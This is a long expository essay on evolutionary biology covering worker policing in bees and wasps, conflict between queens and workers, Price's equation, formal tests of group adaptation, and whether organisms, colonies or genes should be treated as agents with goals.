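Honeybee workers can police one another's eggs only if they can tell those eggs from the queen's. In rare lineages that biologists call anarchistic, workers lay while the queen is present, and many of their eggs escape policing. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that these eggs carry high levels of certain esters normally typical of the queen. The workers also make more of one of the queen's pheromones.

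Cape honeybee workers imitate several of the queen's scents. They can enter colonies of another African subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, where the resident workers treat them as queens and the intruders take over reproduction. Cape workers can also produce daughters without mating, so a successful imitator can leave more workers like herself.

The most direct sign of evasion is workers' sons that reach adulthood in a colony with a living queen. Biologists are less certain how the eggs escape. Early studies suggested that the esters mark an egg as the queen's, but later evidence pointed to other compounds that they have not yet identified.

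Oi and colleagues tested whether workers of the common wasp could evade policing in a similar way. Fertile queens of this species have much more juvenile hormone than workers. The researchers treated newly emerged workers from 13 colonies with either methoprene, which mimics the hormone, or the solvent alone. Over a week, the workers given methoprene laid roughly 12 times as many eggs as the others, and the chemicals on their eggs were more like those on a queen's eggs. According to the fitted statistical model, nestmates in a typical colony removed about 11 per cent of these eggs within a day, compared with 28 per cent of the other workers' eggs.

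Oi and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when one hormone controls both fertility and scent. A worker that lays queen-like eggs would probably smell fertile herself, and other workers could attack her. Such attacks would be a further restriction, aimed at the worker instead of her eggs. They occur in some ants, bees and wasps, but it isn't known whether they occur in common wasps.

Without such attacks, the hormonal link could help a worker cheat, because raising her hormone level would make her both more fertile and better disguised. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of how evasion could work than of what prevents it. A worker's small body might limit how much hormone she can make, but this is untested.

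### Harm to traits that nobody contests

These conflicts may affect more than the trait in dispute. Some biologists have suggested treating a colony as a single organism in its foraging, where its members have little to disagree about, but not in how it divides food between male and female brood. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, show why foraging and food division may be difficult to separate.

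The model represents an organism or colony as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Two parties influence the traits, and each has its own best point. Each new mutation is tied to one party and spreads if it brings the traits closer to that party's best point, regardless of its effect on the other party.

Suppose the best sex ratio is at 0 for the queen and at 1 for the workers, while the best level of foraging is at 0 for both. A colony starts at the queen's best point, with both traits at 0. A mutation in a gene that acts in workers moves the sex ratio to 0.7 and foraging to 0.6. The mutation spreads because it reduces the distance from the workers' best point from 1 to √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67, even though it makes foraging worse for both parties. A mutation in a gene that acts in the queen could then move the sex ratio to 0.1 and foraging to −0.8. This reduces the distance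 from her best point from 0.92 to 0.81 but makes foraging worse again. The traits would keep getting closer to their best values if there were no conflict, but the conflict prevents them from ever settling.

Even the contested trait can end up at a value neither party wants. If the sex ratio starts at 0.5, a mutation that benefits the workers can move it to almost 1.5, which is slightly closer to their optimum of 1. A mutation that benefits the queen can then move it to almost −1.5, which is slightly closer to her optimum of 0.

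In simulations with two or more traits, the average distance from each party's best point was greater than the distance between the two best points. Each party would have done better in the long run by letting the other have its way. But selection doesn't favour giving in, because a party that gave in would be worse off after the next mutation. The harm was greatest when the two parties had equal influence. The total distance from the best point grew roughly with the square root of the number of traits.

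The harm to uncontested traits disappears if each mutation affects only one trait, a property Rautiala and Gardner call modularity. Selection can then improve foraging while the conflict over the sex ratio continues. They suggest that modularity was crucial in the evolution of bodies and insect colonies.

Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, warn that conflict over the sex ratio could substantially harm other traits in real colonies. The extent of the harm would depend on how many traits a typical mutation changes. Rautiala and Gardner assumed in their simulations either that every mutation changes all the traits at random or that each changes only one, and that mutations of every size are equally likely. Their results show that conflict over one trait can make others worse, but can't be used to estimate how much conflict between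 queen and workers over the sex ratio impairs a colony's foraging.

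## Testing whether the whole can be modelled as one maximizer

The members of a group may agree about everything they could do without the group behaving as if it were maximizing something. To find out when agreement does lead to such behaviour, Gardner and Grafen compared two pieces of mathematics. One describes how natural selection changes gene frequencies in a population divided into groups. The other, from economics, describes an agent with an objective. If the two always match, a biologist can work out what selection will do by asking what would be best for the group; otherwise, that question will sometimes give the wrong answer.

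### Selection between groups and within them

According to George Price's equation, selection changes the average value of a heritable trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each individual's distance from the average in one quantity by its distance from the average in the other, then averaging the results. If individuals with a gene have more young than average, the covariance is positive and the gene becomes more common.

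Critics have compared Price's equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation follows from definitions and can't predict anything by itself. But he replies that a child learning football does need to know that the aim is to score more goals, and that the equation similarly defines what selection is in any population.

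In a population divided into groups, the covariance splits into two parts. Let *p* be the frequency of a gene in an individual and *w* the individual's expected number of offspring, divided by the population's average. Let *P* and *W* be the averages of *p* and *w* in a group. If the groups are of equal size and there is no mutation or distortion of meiosis, the expected change in the gene's frequency is

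Cov(*W*, *P*) + the average over groups of Cov(*w*, *p*).

Cov(*W*, *P*) is selection between groups, which is positive if groups with more copies of the gene have more offspring. The rest is selection within groups, which is positive if carriers have more offspring than other members of their own group.

The game of A and B shows how a restriction affects the two parts. Suppose half of a population works and half grabs, offspring behave like their parent, and individuals pair up at random. In a quarter of the pairs, both individuals work and get 5 each. In another quarter, both grab and get 3 each. In the remaining half, the grabber gets 6 and the worker gets 2. The average payoff is 4. The table gives the change in the grabbers' share of the population in percentage points.

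| Arrangement | Selection between pairs | Selection within pairs | Grabbers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, no restriction | −6.25 | +12.5 | 56.25% |
| Random pairs, equal split | −6.25 | 0 | 43.75% |
| Clonal pairs, no restriction | −12.5 | 0 | 37.5% |

Without a restriction, grabbers gain more at their partners' expense than they lose by being in less productive pairs, so grabbing spreads. If pairs form at random again, the average payoff falls from 4 to 3.875. Assuming that pairs evolve towards higher payoffs would therefore predict the wrong direction of change.

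An equal split gives each member of a mixed pair 4. When partners always have the same expected success, no gene can be associated with higher success within a pair, so the covariance within the pair is zero. Clonal pairs also have no selection within them, because clones carry the same genes. Even if one clone did better than the other, this would not favour one gene over another.

### Describing the group as an agent

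Economists describe an agent's problem with an optimization program, which consists of a set of strategies the agent could adopt, the one it adopts, and an objective function that scores each strategy. An optimal strategy is one with the highest score in the set.

Gardner and Grafen treat the group as the agent. Its strategy is its phenotype, meaning everything about the group that its members' genes affect, and its strategy set contains every phenotype it could have. They chose expected reproductive success as the group's objective because most writers on superorganisms assume it. A group could be an agent with a different objective, and they suggest that a kind of inclusive fitness for groups might work in more cases. Nobody had found such a measure when they wrote.

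An optimization program describes a problem without implying that anyone has solved it. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) cites the theologian William Paley's observation that even a broken watch shows signs of purpose. Similarly, selection could have shaped a group's traits for the group's success even if the group falls well short of the best it could do.

The deliberately simple model assumes that all groups are the same size, that a group's phenotype depends only on its members' genes, and that groups affect one another only by competing for places in the next generation. It also leaves out mutation and meiotic drive, so a test of whether a colony can count as one agent assumes that the restriction on the genes inside each member already works.

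### The six correspondences

Gardner and Grafen looked for six links between how well groups do and what selection does:

1. If every group does as well as a group possibly could, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
2. If every group does as well as possible, no rare new gene can spread.
3. If every group falls short of the best by the same amount, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
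4. If every group falls short by the same amount, at least one new gene could spread.
5. If some groups do better than others, selection changes each gene's frequency by the covariance between the gene and group success.
6. If no gene is changing in frequency and no new gene could spread, every group does as well as possible.

The first five links go from the groups' success to predictions about selection. The sixth goes in the opposite direction, and biologists rely on it when they infer from a population's stability that its groups are well adapted. Grafen had already proved equivalent links for single organisms, with inclusive fitness as the objective.

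All six hold for clonal groups. All but 4 and 6 hold for groups of unlike members whose competition is completely repressed. Gardner and Grafen could prove none of them for groups whose members differ and can compete.

In groups of the last kind, links 2, 4 and 6 can all fail in the unrestricted game. When everyone works, every pair has the highest possible total, but a rare grabber gets 6 while others get 5, so a new gene can spread, contrary to link 2. When everyone grabs, every pair falls equally short of that total, but a rare worker gets 2 while others get 3. If working is the only alternative to grabbing, no new gene can spread, contrary to link 4, and the population is stable without being optimal, contrary to link 6.

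Complete repression in this model means that members of a group have equal *expected* success, though their actual success can be very unequal. A colony in which one female becomes queen and the rest become sterile workers would qualify if each had the same chance of becoming queen. An earlier verbal model by David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober required equal actual success, which would rule out sterile workers.

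### Agreement without the best outcome

Links 4 and 6 fail under repression because a better group may need several new genes at once. Suppose the members of a population live in pairs, and partners always have the same expected success. Pairs of residents score 1. Two new types, X and Y, do complementary jobs, so a pair with one of each scores 1.5. A pair with only one of the new types scores 0.9, because either job is useless without the other.

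When X first appears, nearly every X is paired with a resident and scores 0.9, while most residents score 1, so X becomes about 10 per cent rarer in each generation and dies out. Y does the same if it appears alone. Appearing together doesn't help them much. If each makes up 1 per cent of the population, an X meets a Y only one time in a hundred and scores 0.906 on average, compared with 0.998 for a resident.

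No individual in this population is in conflict with its partner, because whatever raises one partner's expected success raises the other's by the same amount. Both would therefore rank a pair of X and Y above every alternative. The population nevertheless stays at 1, because no single mutation can produce such a pair. If X and Y are equally common, each with frequency *f*, an X scores 0.9 + 0.6*f* on average and a resident scores 1 − 0.2*f*, so X and Y spread only if each already makes up more than an eighth of the population.

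Clonal groups avoid this problem because one genotype determines the whole group's traits. If some genotype would make a group score 1.5, the first individual with that genotype founds a group in which everyone has it. Gardner and Grafen still don't claim that clonal groups will be optimal, since the right mutation may never occur, but selection favours it if it does.

Repression also works better when each improvement helps on its own. In Frank's model of policing, any reduction in grabbing helps the group, so members that share the whole resource equally can reach the best outcome in small steps. Agreement among the parts predicts the success of the whole less reliably when improvements depend on new types meeting.

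### Whether policing is a group adaptation

Gardner and Grafen reserve the term "group adaptation" for traits that selection has shaped as if to maximize the group's success. On their account, this requires an end to selection within groups. Policing is one way to end it, so policing has to come before any group adaptation. They conclude that policing is a cause of group adaptation and can't be a group adaptation itself.

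Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reject this argument in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. They start from a principle they attribute to the biologist George C. Williams, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. A worm's gut improves the soil, but it evolved because it feeds the worm, so it isn't an adaptation for improving soil.

On this view, selection between groups is necessary for a group adaptation but doesn't guarantee one. If selfishness takes over a population despite selection between groups, it is not a group adaptation. Sober and Wilson apply the term to traits that evolved because selection between groups dominated. For example, punishing cheats may harm the punisher in some way and benefit everyone in its group. If such punishment spreads because groups with punishers do better, Sober and Wilson count it as a group adaptation, even though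 members were still competing when it evolved.

In the game of A and B, working meets only one of the two definitions if the partners in each pair split nine tenths of their total equally and divide the rest as before. Selection within pairs then favours grabbing by 1.25 percentage points, while selection between pairs opposes it by 6.25, so working spreads. Sober and Wilson would call working a group adaptation because selection between pairs dominates. By Gardner and Grafen's strict definition it isn't one, because some selection within pairs remains.

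Sober and Wilson also object that Gardner and Grafen treat the levels unequally. Under an equal split, workers never do better than their partners, so only selection between pairs can make working spread. Yet working raises inclusive fitness, so on Gardner and Grafen's account it is an adaptation of the individual as well. Sober and Wilson find it odd to credit individuals with an adaptation when there was no selection among individuals within any group.

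In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke found that neither side had made the logical error the other alleged. She explains that they put the same events in a different order. In Gardner and Grafen's account, policing appears, selection within groups ends, and then group adaptations follow. Sober and Wilson think selection between groups becomes the stronger force first and then produces adaptations, including policing.

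Sober and Wilson argued that without selection for the good of the group, the evolution of policing would be a "happy coincidence". Clarke replies that selection on workers within a colony can explain policing through the workers' relatedness to the males. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this a "crane of coercion", in which conflict within the colony produces the mechanism that then suppresses it.

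Clarke thinks each position has a drawback. Gardner and Grafen avoid contradiction only by using "adaptation" in two senses, for traits that selection favours across the whole population and for traits produced by selection at one particular level. Sober and Wilson allow a group to have adaptations before it is an organism, so they lack a clear account of what makes a group an organism.

Policing may be a group adaptation in some real cases but not others. In Frank's model, policing spreads only because it makes the group more successful, so it is a group adaptation by Sober and Wilson's definition. In a honeybee colony with many fathers, a worker can gain by policing even if policing changes only whose sons the colony rears. Colonies with and without policing would then be equally successful, and there would be no reason to call it a group adaptation, even by Sober and Wilson's definition.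 There would be more reason to if it spread by raising the colony's output. Whether honeybee policing is a group adaptation in their sense therefore depends partly on how much relatedness and output each contributed to its evolution, which biologists haven't settled.

Gardner and Grafen's argument is also about how policing begins. Once competition within groups has ended completely, a mutation that lets groups police with fewer resources can spread only by making groups more successful. By their definition, that improvement could be a group adaptation even if the original policing was not.

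### Which genes the test has to cover

The first and third links predict that no gene will change in frequency. *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) shows that the results depend on whether this prediction covers only "actual" genes, those now in the population, or all "possible" genes. The possible genes include a neutral mutation that has not happened but could have occurred in any set of individuals.

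The choice between actual and possible genes matters even for single organisms. Suppose that animals with two copies of allele *A* or two copies of allele *B* die young, while those with one of each survive. If the two alleles are equally common, they remain so, although the animals differ greatly in success. Link 5 requires that such differences let selection change how common some gene is. If the animals are alike in all their other genes, this is true only when possible genes are counted, because a neutral mutation that happened to be in the survivors would become more common. Grafen's original proof for single organisms used possible genes for this reason.

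Groups with repressed competition can end up in the same position. Suppose X and Y have replaced the residents and are equally common. Half of the pairs have one of each and score 1.5, while the rest have two of the same type and score 0.9. Both types average 1.2, so neither changes in frequency, despite the large differences between pairs. Okasha and Paternotte make the same point with groups of four, where those with two members of each type do best.

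For clonal groups, the difficulty comes from genes that could arise by mutation. Suppose every group does as well as it could, but one member of each has more offspring because the others help it. No existing gene changes in frequency, because the members of a group are genetically identical. But a neutral mutation in the favoured members would become more common, so links 1 and 3 fail. They hold only if the members of a clonal group have equal expected success.

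The table gives Okasha and Paternotte's results for the first five links. They leave out link 6 because it follows from 4 and 5.

| | Actual genes only | All possible genes |
|---|---|---|
| Single organisms | Link 5 fails | All hold |
| Clonal groups | All hold | Links 1 and 3 fail if members differ in success |
| Groups with complete repression | Link 5 fails | All hold |

So clonal groups are the better candidates for a single agent on one reading, and groups with complete repression are better on the other. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the readings, but they note that some biologists would welcome the result favouring complete repression, because a cluster of clones that never interact seems a poor example of a superorganism.

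In their table, link 4 also holds for groups with complete repression, which Gardner and Grafen had denied. To prove this link for single organisms, Grafen assumed that mutation could produce any phenotype, even one that needs several mutations at once. Okasha and Paternotte argue that one could just as well assume simultaneous mutations in several members of a group. The assumption may be less realistic for groups, but they regard that as a question of fact. The comparison is fair, and it means that the failure in the example of X and Y is not unique to groups. But it doesn't make the failure less likely in nature, where X and Y would have to arise at about the same time and end up together.

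Okasha and Paternotte prove that, on the reading that covers all possible genes, the links hold if and only if the members of each group have equal expected success. This equality is necessary because, if some members could expect more offspring than others, a neutral mutation carried by every member with above-average success and by nobody else would spread within the group. Selection within groups would then not be zero for that gene. In Frank's model, equal expected success corresponds to sharing the whole resource equally (*a* = 1), which is also the point at which unlike members agree fully.

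### Equal success for the right reason

Equal success within groups can arise without a restriction. Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer, in which each animal runs fast for its own benefit, from a fleet herd of deer, which is organized for speed. Suppose some herds contain only fast deer, with three fawns each, and others only slow deer, with one fawn each. Success is equal within every herd and all the selection is between herds, so the herds pass the test even if the deer ignore one another.

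Okasha and Paternotte therefore add the condition that the links must hold for the right reason. To check it, they imagine introducing genetic variation into the groups. If a slow deer replaced one of the fast ones, it would have one fawn while the rest of the herd still had three. The deer had equal success only because they were alike, so Okasha and Paternotte say they merely had identical fates. In the game with an equal split, replacing one of two workers with a grabber lowers both partners' payoffs from 5 to 4. The payoffs stay equal because of the split, even though the partners now differ, and Okasha and Paternotte call this a common fate.

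Fair meiosis meets this condition because replacing one of an organism's two alleles with a different one still leaves both with an equal chance of being passed on, unless the new allele is a distorter, which biases transmission in its own favour.

The statistical method behind the condition is contextual analysis, which separates the effect of an individual's own trait on its success from the effect of its group's average. For the game of A and B, let *g* be 1 for a grabber and 0 for a worker, and let *G* be the average of *g* in the pair. The unrestricted payoffs then fit the formula

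payoff = 5 + 4*g* − 6*G*.

An individual gains from its own grabbing and loses from grabbing in its pair. Under an equal split, the formula becomes 5 − 2*G*, so an individual's actions affect it only through their effect on the pair, as expected if the restriction works.

Gardner and Grafen argued that their test supports Price's way of dividing selection, because the links depend on the absence of selection within groups. Okasha and Paternotte reply that one can state both this condition and the requirement about the right reason using either Price's method or contextual analysis. Gardner objects that contextual analysis measures effects on the success of individuals, so the group is never the thing being selected. This is a disagreement about what to call group selection. Both methods give the same total change in the game, but contextual analysis identifies a restriction more directly.

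It still can't replace the thought experiment, because when every herd is uniform, an individual's speed always equals its herd's average, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Okasha and Paternotte conclude that a real group adaptation differs from a lucky benefit to the group in its causes, which statistics on the existing population can't always reveal. A biologist would have to find out what happens in mixed groups, as researchers do when they place worker-laid eggs in a colony with a queen.

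### Colonies with one queen and sterile workers

Gardner and Grafen's model treats the members of a group as interchangeable at the start of each generation, so it fits poorly with insect colonies, which are divided into queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner extended the test to colonies with one queen and any number of sterile workers. Because only the queen reproduces, the colony's success equals hers, a gene reaches the next generation only if she carries it, and selection within colonies is zero.

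They considered three possibilities for whose genes determine what a colony does.

- If only the queen's genes matter, the workers are in effect part of her body, and the result is the same as for a single organism. Twyman and Gardner include this case for its logic and don't consider it realistic.
- If only the workers' genes matter, the queen transmits the genes but her own copies have no effect on the colony.
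- If both matter, selection can act on the queen's contribution directly and on the workers' contribution through the copies that she shares with them.

All six links hold in all three cases, but when workers' genes matter, link 5 may hold only in a trivial sense. Suppose all the workers were captives unrelated to the queen. A gene that made them forage better would raise the colony's output, but the queen would be no more likely than any other queen to carry it. The covariance between the gene and colony success would be zero, so the gene's frequency would not change. Link 5 would still hold, since it correctly predicts this, but the colony would never improve.

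Any positive relatedness between queen and workers is enough for selection to act on the workers' genes, and lower relatedness only weakens its effect. Real queens are positively related to their workers however many males they mate with, because extra mates lower only the workers' relatedness to one another. Twyman and Gardner suggest that this is why queens in many species could evolve to mate with several males after workers had committed to their caste. Extra mates can benefit the colony, for example by supplying enough sperm for a larger workforce, and high relatedness is no longer needed for selection to favour what benefits the colony.

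Twyman and Gardner also changed how new genes enter the model, introducing them in whole groups, as if a colony had migrated from another population. Gardner and Grafen had introduced them in single individuals, which then had to find suitable partners. In the new version, if a better kind of group is possible, it can arrive complete and have more offspring than the resident groups. Twyman and Gardner suggest that this would restore links 4 and 6 for groups with complete repression, so that all six links would hold.

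In the example of X and Y, the suggestion works for one generation. A migrant pair of X and Y scores 1.5, so both types become 1.5 times as common. But if their offspring then pair up at random, nearly all of them have residents as partners and score 0.9. After four such generations, each type is at 1.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.98 of its frequency on arrival. The better kind of group can take over only if it produces more groups like itself. A migrant group can do this if its offspring stay together, or if a single founder carries everything the new group needs. Repressing competition does not by itself ensure either condition.

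The result for insect colonies holds only under strict conditions. If workers can have offspring, or if a colony has several queens, selection can act within colonies and all six links fail. Twyman and Gardner note that complete control of reproduction by one queen is rare, and known only in some stingless bees and ants. Their model has no separate sexes, so it leaves out conflict over the sex ratio. It describes colonies whose workers are already sterile and doesn't explain how they became sterile.

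Honeybees fail the strict version of this test because workers can lay eggs, even though only about one male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Gardner and Grafen still think most traits of a honeybee colony can be understood as serving the colony's success. They point out that the theory of individual adaptation has been very successful even though it also relies on an ideal, unbiased meiosis, which no species meets perfectly.

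This is a reasonable defence, but the test can't show how much competition is too much, because each link either holds or fails. The size of the two parts of Price's equation is a better guide. In the game where partners share nine tenths of their total equally, selection between pairs alone would reduce the share of grabbers by 6.25 percentage points, and the actual fall is 5. Treating each pair as a maximizer therefore gives the right direction and roughly the right speed. The same amount of competition would matter far more in large groups of strangers, as in Frank's model. Such groups differ little in their average make-up, so selection between them is weak and even slight competition within them can outweigh it.

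## Deciding whether to say that the whole has one goal

Biologists often explain behaviour by saying what an animal wants. They might say that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold, or that a mother rat kills malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste food on them. Gardner and Grafen's six correspondences show when a model justifies speaking of a whole group in this way, but no real organism or colony meets the model's conditions exactly. A biologist studying a particular fly or beehive therefore still has to decide whether it helps to say that the whole has one goal.

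### Unity of purpose

Okasha points out that functions belong to traits, while goals belong to whole organisms. A biologist can work out the function of each trait separately, even if the traits work against one another. A biologist who says that the organism has a goal also claims that its traits evolved because they all contributed to its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose.

He compares it with what we expect of people, whose goals should more or less fit together and whose actions should further those goals. If someone falls too far short in either respect, we can no longer explain their actions by what they want. Organisms can fall short in the same two ways.

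An ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is like a person with conflicting goals. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, the infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant's other behaviour, such as foraging, still serves its survival and reproduction. The ant's genes may all favour the same goal, but the fluke's genes also affect what the ant does, so a restriction such as fair meiosis could not prevent this conflict.

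Okasha's other example is a hypothetical mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pups that don't carry it. Suppose half of a litter of eight normally survives, and two of the four survivors carry the gene. If the mother kills the four pups without it, and the extra milk allows three of the four carriers to survive, the gene is in three surviving pups instead of two. But the mother has three surviving pups instead of four, and an allele on another chromosome is in an average of 1.5 instead of 2, so selection on the rest of her genome favours suppressing the gene. A biologist could explain why the gene spread, but not by saying what the mouse was trying to achieve, because the killing leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

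For an organism to have unity of purpose, the genes that shape its traits must have the same evolutionary interests, or nearly so. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* quotes a passage from Okasha's 2018 book, which says that organisms suppress internal conflict by "restricting the feasible set", giving their parts a common interest. The parts then agree on action, but the genes can still have different objectives, because selection can build traits only from the options that genes have. A claim about the organism's goal therefore holds only as long as the restriction does. For example, a mouse with a t-haplotype has less unity of purpose than an otherwise identical mouse without one.

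### Judging an agent by its predictions

Gardner (2019) reviews Okasha's book in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* and objects that Okasha concentrates on whether the word "agent" describes organisms well. Scientists routinely use models that attribute false properties to things. For example, models of rabbit populations allow fractions of a rabbit, and biologists accept this because the models help explain how the populations rise and fall. Gardner thinks biologists should likewise judge talk of agents by whether it helps them make testable predictions.

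Naming an agent is useful because a trait can only have a best value for someone or something. Once a biologist has named an agent and its goal, she can calculate which value would serve that goal best and predict how the trait should vary between species or circumstances. She doesn't have to believe that any animal has reached the best value.

The choice of agent can greatly change what a biologist predicts. The wood ants killed male brood only in colonies whose queen had mated once. A biologist who treated the workers as the agents would predict this, but one who treated the queen as the agent would not.

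Gardner wants evolutionary theory to guide this choice. In 1930 R. A. Fisher proved a theorem about how natural selection changes fitness. Okasha warns that the theorem doesn't show that evolution leads to perfect adaptation. Gardner replies that it matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximizing its fitness as the agent's goal. Where relatives interact, a modified theorem implies that the goal is to maximize inclusive fitness. A version for groups identifies the group as an agent only if selection within groups is absent or negligible.

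The two approaches give different answers about clones. If every deer in a herd of clones runs fast to save itself, Okasha would call the speed an adaptation of the individual deer, not of the herd. Gardner sees no need to choose, because the best speed for the deer is also the best for the herd, so both viewpoints lead to the same prediction. Likewise, a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can count either as a cell maximizing its inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection.

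Gardner's criterion is the more useful of the two for biologists because it lets them find out that they have chosen the wrong agent. It also explains what goes wrong with the ant and the mouse. Someone who predicts what an infected ant will do in the evening from the ant's own fitness will expect it to stay off the grass. But two viewpoints that agree today may disagree about a change. For example, if a mutation made one deer in the herd slower but more fertile, what is best for that deer's genes could differ from what is best for the herd.

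### Treating genes as agents

When an organism lacks unity of purpose, a biologist can instead ask how each of its genes could benefit. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define conflict within a genome as its genes having different agendas. They use "gene" to mean a particular piece of DNA or RNA, not an allele, which may have copies in thousands of bodies.

The distinction between an allele and a particular piece of DNA matters for imprinted genes, which act differently depending on the parent they came from. An allele has no fixed interest in the mother's relatives, because it came from the mother in some animals and from the father in others, whereas a particular piece of DNA came from only one parent. Gardner treats such a piece as a miniature organism that maximizes its inclusive fitness, so it can be altruistic as well as selfish.

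This way of thinking can produce predictions that are hard to reach by considering the organism alone. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) uses game theory to predict which side should win when genes from the mother and the father pull a trait in opposite directions. Each escalation puts the whole body at risk, so genes that can tolerate more risk have an advantage and can deter the other side from responding.

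Suppose the death of a fetus allows its mother to rear one more offspring, by a different male. The gene copy that the fetus inherited from its mother has a 1/2 chance of being in the new offspring, so the expected loss is only half a copy. For the copy inherited from its father, the loss is a whole copy. A dangerous escalation therefore risks a smaller loss for the maternal copy than for the paternal one. Someone who treated the fetus as a single agent would have no reason to expect the two copies to differ.

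The approach can also mislead. Chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, usually come from only one parent, as mitochondria do. They should therefore have similar conflicts with genes in the nucleus, but Ågren and Patten report that such conflicts seem to be vanishingly rare. They warn that focusing on selfish genes can make biologists rely too heavily on conflict as an explanation. They also quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says "it can be hard to stop" thinking in terms of little agents.

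*Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) accepts that an organism can be treated as an optimizer when its genes agree about what is best. When they don't, it suggests thinking of the organism as an arbiter among competing interests. The biologist Alan Grafen had proposed identifying the organism's interests with those of the largest set of genes that are passed on together, but imprinting and recombination can divide the genome so finely that no set predominates.

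An arbiter could still act as if it had one goal, provided it settled every dispute on the same terms. Suppose an animal can help a maternal half-sibling by feeding it and, separately, by grooming it. In each case, giving up *x* offspring lets the half-sibling have 4√*x* more. As in the earlier example, the best *x* is 1 for a maternally expressed gene and 0 for a paternally expressed one. If a maternally expressed gene controls feeding and a paternally expressed one controls grooming, the animal gives up one offspring and the half-sibling has four more.

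The animal could have provided the same help while giving up half as many offspring. If it gave up 0.25 offspring for feeding and 0.25 for grooming, the half-sibling would gain two offspring from each. Both genes would do better, because each would get the same benefit from the half-sibling and lose less through the animal. So no matter how much weight we give to the half-sibling's offspring, we can't describe the divided animal as maximizing a single quantity. We have to compare the two traits to see that they lack a common goal, because each makes sense on its own.

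### How much conflict is too much

Okasha's condition allows some conflict, since he requires that conflict within the genome be absent "or nearly enough". The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, thinks this weakens the condition, because if unity comes in degrees, a lack of it can't force a biologist to treat the genes as agents instead of the organism. Okasha says that male sterility is a goal of a plant's mitochondrial genes and not of the plant, but Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates it.

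His other example is the red fire ant, whose workers decapitate some of their own species' queens. The victims carry two copies of one allele of the gene *Gp-9*, while the killers have a different combination and can detect the difference, probably by smell. One could say that the allele the victims lack is eliminating its rival. But it takes a whole ant to kill a queen, so one could also treat the worker as the agent.

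Wilson is right that the vocabulary can be stretched to fit either case, but Gardner's criterion helps to choose between the descriptions. If mitochondrial genes are the agents, the genes that reverse male sterility should be in the nucleus, and they are. Saying that the plant tolerates male sterility would give us no reason to look there. In the fire ant, if killing queens benefits only the *Gp-9* allele and harms the workers' other genes, selection should favour suppressors among those genes. We would have no such reason to expect suppressors if the killing served the whole worker.

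Biologists still want to know how much conflict an organism contains. *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (Patten, Schenkel and Ågren, 2023) discusses the "paradox of the organism", which is that organisms seem coherent and purposeful although selfish genes and cancer cells can erode them from within. According to the talk *formalizing the paradox of the organism*, measuring this threat requires mathematics that relates the organism's agenda to those of its parts.

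Queller and Strassmann suggested judging cooperation and conflict separately, and treating a group as an organism if it has a great deal of cooperation and very little conflict. This prevents the common mistake of treating a lack of conflict as enough. Deer that ignore one another have little conflict, but they don't form an organism, because they don't cooperate either. *Contextual organismality* notes that a measure of cooperation and conflict that works across such different systems has been hard to find, and that fitness is the only quantity they all share.

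Rautiala and Gardner measure the intensity of a conflict at each point in their space of traits. The intensity is 1 where the traits lie directly between the two parties' best points, because every mutation there that moves the traits closer to one best point moves them further from the other. Elsewhere, some mutations benefit both parties, so the intensity is lower.

A simple calculation shows how much it can vary. As before, suppose the best sex ratio is 0 for the queen and 1 for the workers, and the best level of foraging is the same for both. The colony's sex ratio is 0.5. If very small mutations are equally likely in every direction, we can work out what fraction of those that benefit the queen harm the workers.

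| Distance of foraging from its best level | Share of mutations good for the queen that are bad for the workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 6% |

The queen and workers disagree about the sex ratio equally in every row. When the colony forages badly, most improvements suit both sides, and when it forages perfectly, only their disagreement about the sex ratio is left. So a high intensity doesn't mean the conflict does much harm. If the two sides' best points were a thousandth as far apart, the intensity between them would still be 1, although neither side could gain much by winning. A biologist also needs to know how much fitness is at stake, such as the half an offspring that the divided animal wasted.

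No single threshold is likely to suit every purpose. In a honeybee colony with a queen, someone who assumes that all males are the queen's sons will be wrong about one male in 1,000. But in an ant colony whose queen mated once, the queen favours equal investment in the two sexes, while the workers favour investing three times as much in new queens as in males. Treating that colony as one agent could therefore make a prediction of its sex ratio wrong by a factor of three. In practice, the decision depends on how much the conflict could change the answer about the trait under study. Even an uncontested trait may be unsafe to treat separately if the same mutations also affect a contested one.

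### Individuals, and parts that cannot leave

Some philosophers use restrictions to decide what counts as an individual. Ellen Clarke holds that an individual is something with mechanisms that enable selection to act on it as a unit. One kind, which she calls policing mechanisms, limits selection among its parts, and another kind helps selection act between whole units. She uses "policing" broadly, to cover the single-cell stage at the start of an animal's life as well as the destruction of workers' eggs.

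An advantage of this view is that it doesn't depend on how much conflict is visible. Unlike the herd of equally fast deer, a honeybee colony has a mechanism that limits selection within it and keeps working when new egg-layers appear. But an individual in Clarke's sense need not have one goal. Policing can make a colony a unit of selection while its queen and workers remain in conflict over the sex ratio.

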